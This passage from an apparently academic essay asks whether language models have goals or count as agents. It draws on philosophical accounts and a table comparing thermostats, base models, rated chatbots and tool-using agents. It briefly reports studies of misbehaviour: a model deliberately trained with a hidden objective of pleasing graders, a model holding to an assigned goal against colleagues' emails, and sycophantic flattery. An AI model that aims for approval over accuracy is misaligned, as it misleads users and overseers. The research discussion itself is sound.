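None of these experiments compares a base model with the same model after training on ratings, which would be the obvious way to test whether ratings stabilise a character. Researchers could give both models unfamiliar requests without stating a goal, then check whether assuming that the model wants raters' approval predicts the rated model's behaviour better than the base model's. In a similar test, the model in Anthropic's hidden-objectives audit changed its answers after reading new claims about what graders like, but the researchers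 had deliberately given it that objective.

### Whether language models are agents

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a higher bar. They start from the thought that some things are up to an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does depends on its own history, on the ways it can act, and on its surroundings, and its actions change all three in turn. An agent also forms new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking open anything it finds.

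They conclude that language models are not agents yet. Developers tune a model for particular uses and decide what it should learn from its users, so its behaviour reflects a type of product rather than an individual's experience. Even Coscientist, which searched the web and then ran a chemical reaction in a real laboratory, was carrying out a task given in its prompt.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are more hopeful about the characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. ChatGPT runs each resident, who makes plans, remembers what has happened and acts on those memories. Park and colleagues compared the residents to Disney characters and disclaimed any genuine agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the residents are arguably agents inside the simulation, despite faulty memories and some invented events. They also think that combining such a memory with Coscientist's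 tools might produce an agent outside the simulation.

Their argument supports Sutton less than it might seem to. They treat every autonomous system as directed at goals set by a designer or by nature, but they require an agent to be able to form new goals as well. A chatbot trained on human ratings could therefore have a goal without being an agent. The complaint that people prescribe what the model learns would also need qualification, because evolution determined much of what a squirrel learns.

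Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that there is a single entity that has the goal, even when a model has tools and memory. The underlying model keeps no record between calls. It can answer the same question differently each time, and a small change in wording can change the answer a lot. Any continuity an agent has comes from text that someone feeds back into it, and anyone who edits that text can reverse the agent's earlier decisions.

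How much this matters depends on measurements, as Perrier and Bennett urge. Random variation alone doesn't prevent a goal from explaining behaviour, since a goal can predict that an animal will go left 90% of the time without predicting any one turn. The evidence on sensitivity to changes in input is mixed. Rotating the grids made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal after tens of thousands of tokens, but a couple of extra sentences in the prompt greatly changed how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted its colleagues' emails. For some systems it may be more accurate to attribute the goal to the model together with its prompt.

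### Four systems compared

| System | Does assuming a goal help predict it? | Did training select for an aim, on Butlin's account? | Does it form new goals of its own, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely, because one rule about the switch does as well | No, since it does not learn | No |
| Base model | Within one text, through whichever character it is continuing | No | No |
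| Rated chatbot | Often, if one assumes that it aims for answers people approve of | Disputed, and at most a minimal goal | No |
| Tool-using agent | Often, since the assigned task predicts how it recovers from errors | Yes, if training rewarded early steps for later results | Not yet |

Dung would dispute the entry for base models. He says the best way to predict a sufficiently complex one is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction, which is also the answer Patel gave Sutton. But this is in tension with what he says about calculators. A base model doesn't seek out correct predictions any more than a calculator seeks out correct sums. If it did, it might steer its own writing towards text that is easy to predict, such as one line repeated, and an observer would need some reason to expect that. We can say that a base model continues text plausibly, just as we say that a calculator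 adds, without attributing a goal to either.

The second and third columns of the table can differ. A network that copies every move of DQN, the Atari-playing program, is exactly as predictable as DQN, so the two have the same goal on Dennett's view, but the copy has no goal on Butlin's. The queen-chasing chess program has a different goal on each view, so when it takes the bait, it fails at winning on one view and succeeds at capturing queens on the other. Someone who says the program has a sense of better or worse still has to specify whether that sense is about winning or about capturing queens.

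The two views also differ over goals given in a prompt. The investment model may be told to cut a fund's emissions even if no rater ever rewarded it for doing so. On the learning-history view, its ratings could at most have selected for something general, such as following instructions in ways people approve of. On Dennett's view, the model has the goal of cutting emissions as long as that goal predicts its trades, and editing the prompt can give it a different goal without changing its weights. Ratings would then matter more for making the model adopt goals people give it than for producing any particular goal.

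The two views agree most closely about flattery. If training rewarded approval, and an observer can predict a chatbot's answers by asking what the user would like to hear, then both views imply that the chatbot aims to please the user. But this needs checking for each model. The least sycophantic model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested hardly ever agreed when it shouldn't have, so predicting its answers by assuming that it wanted to please would have failed almost every time.
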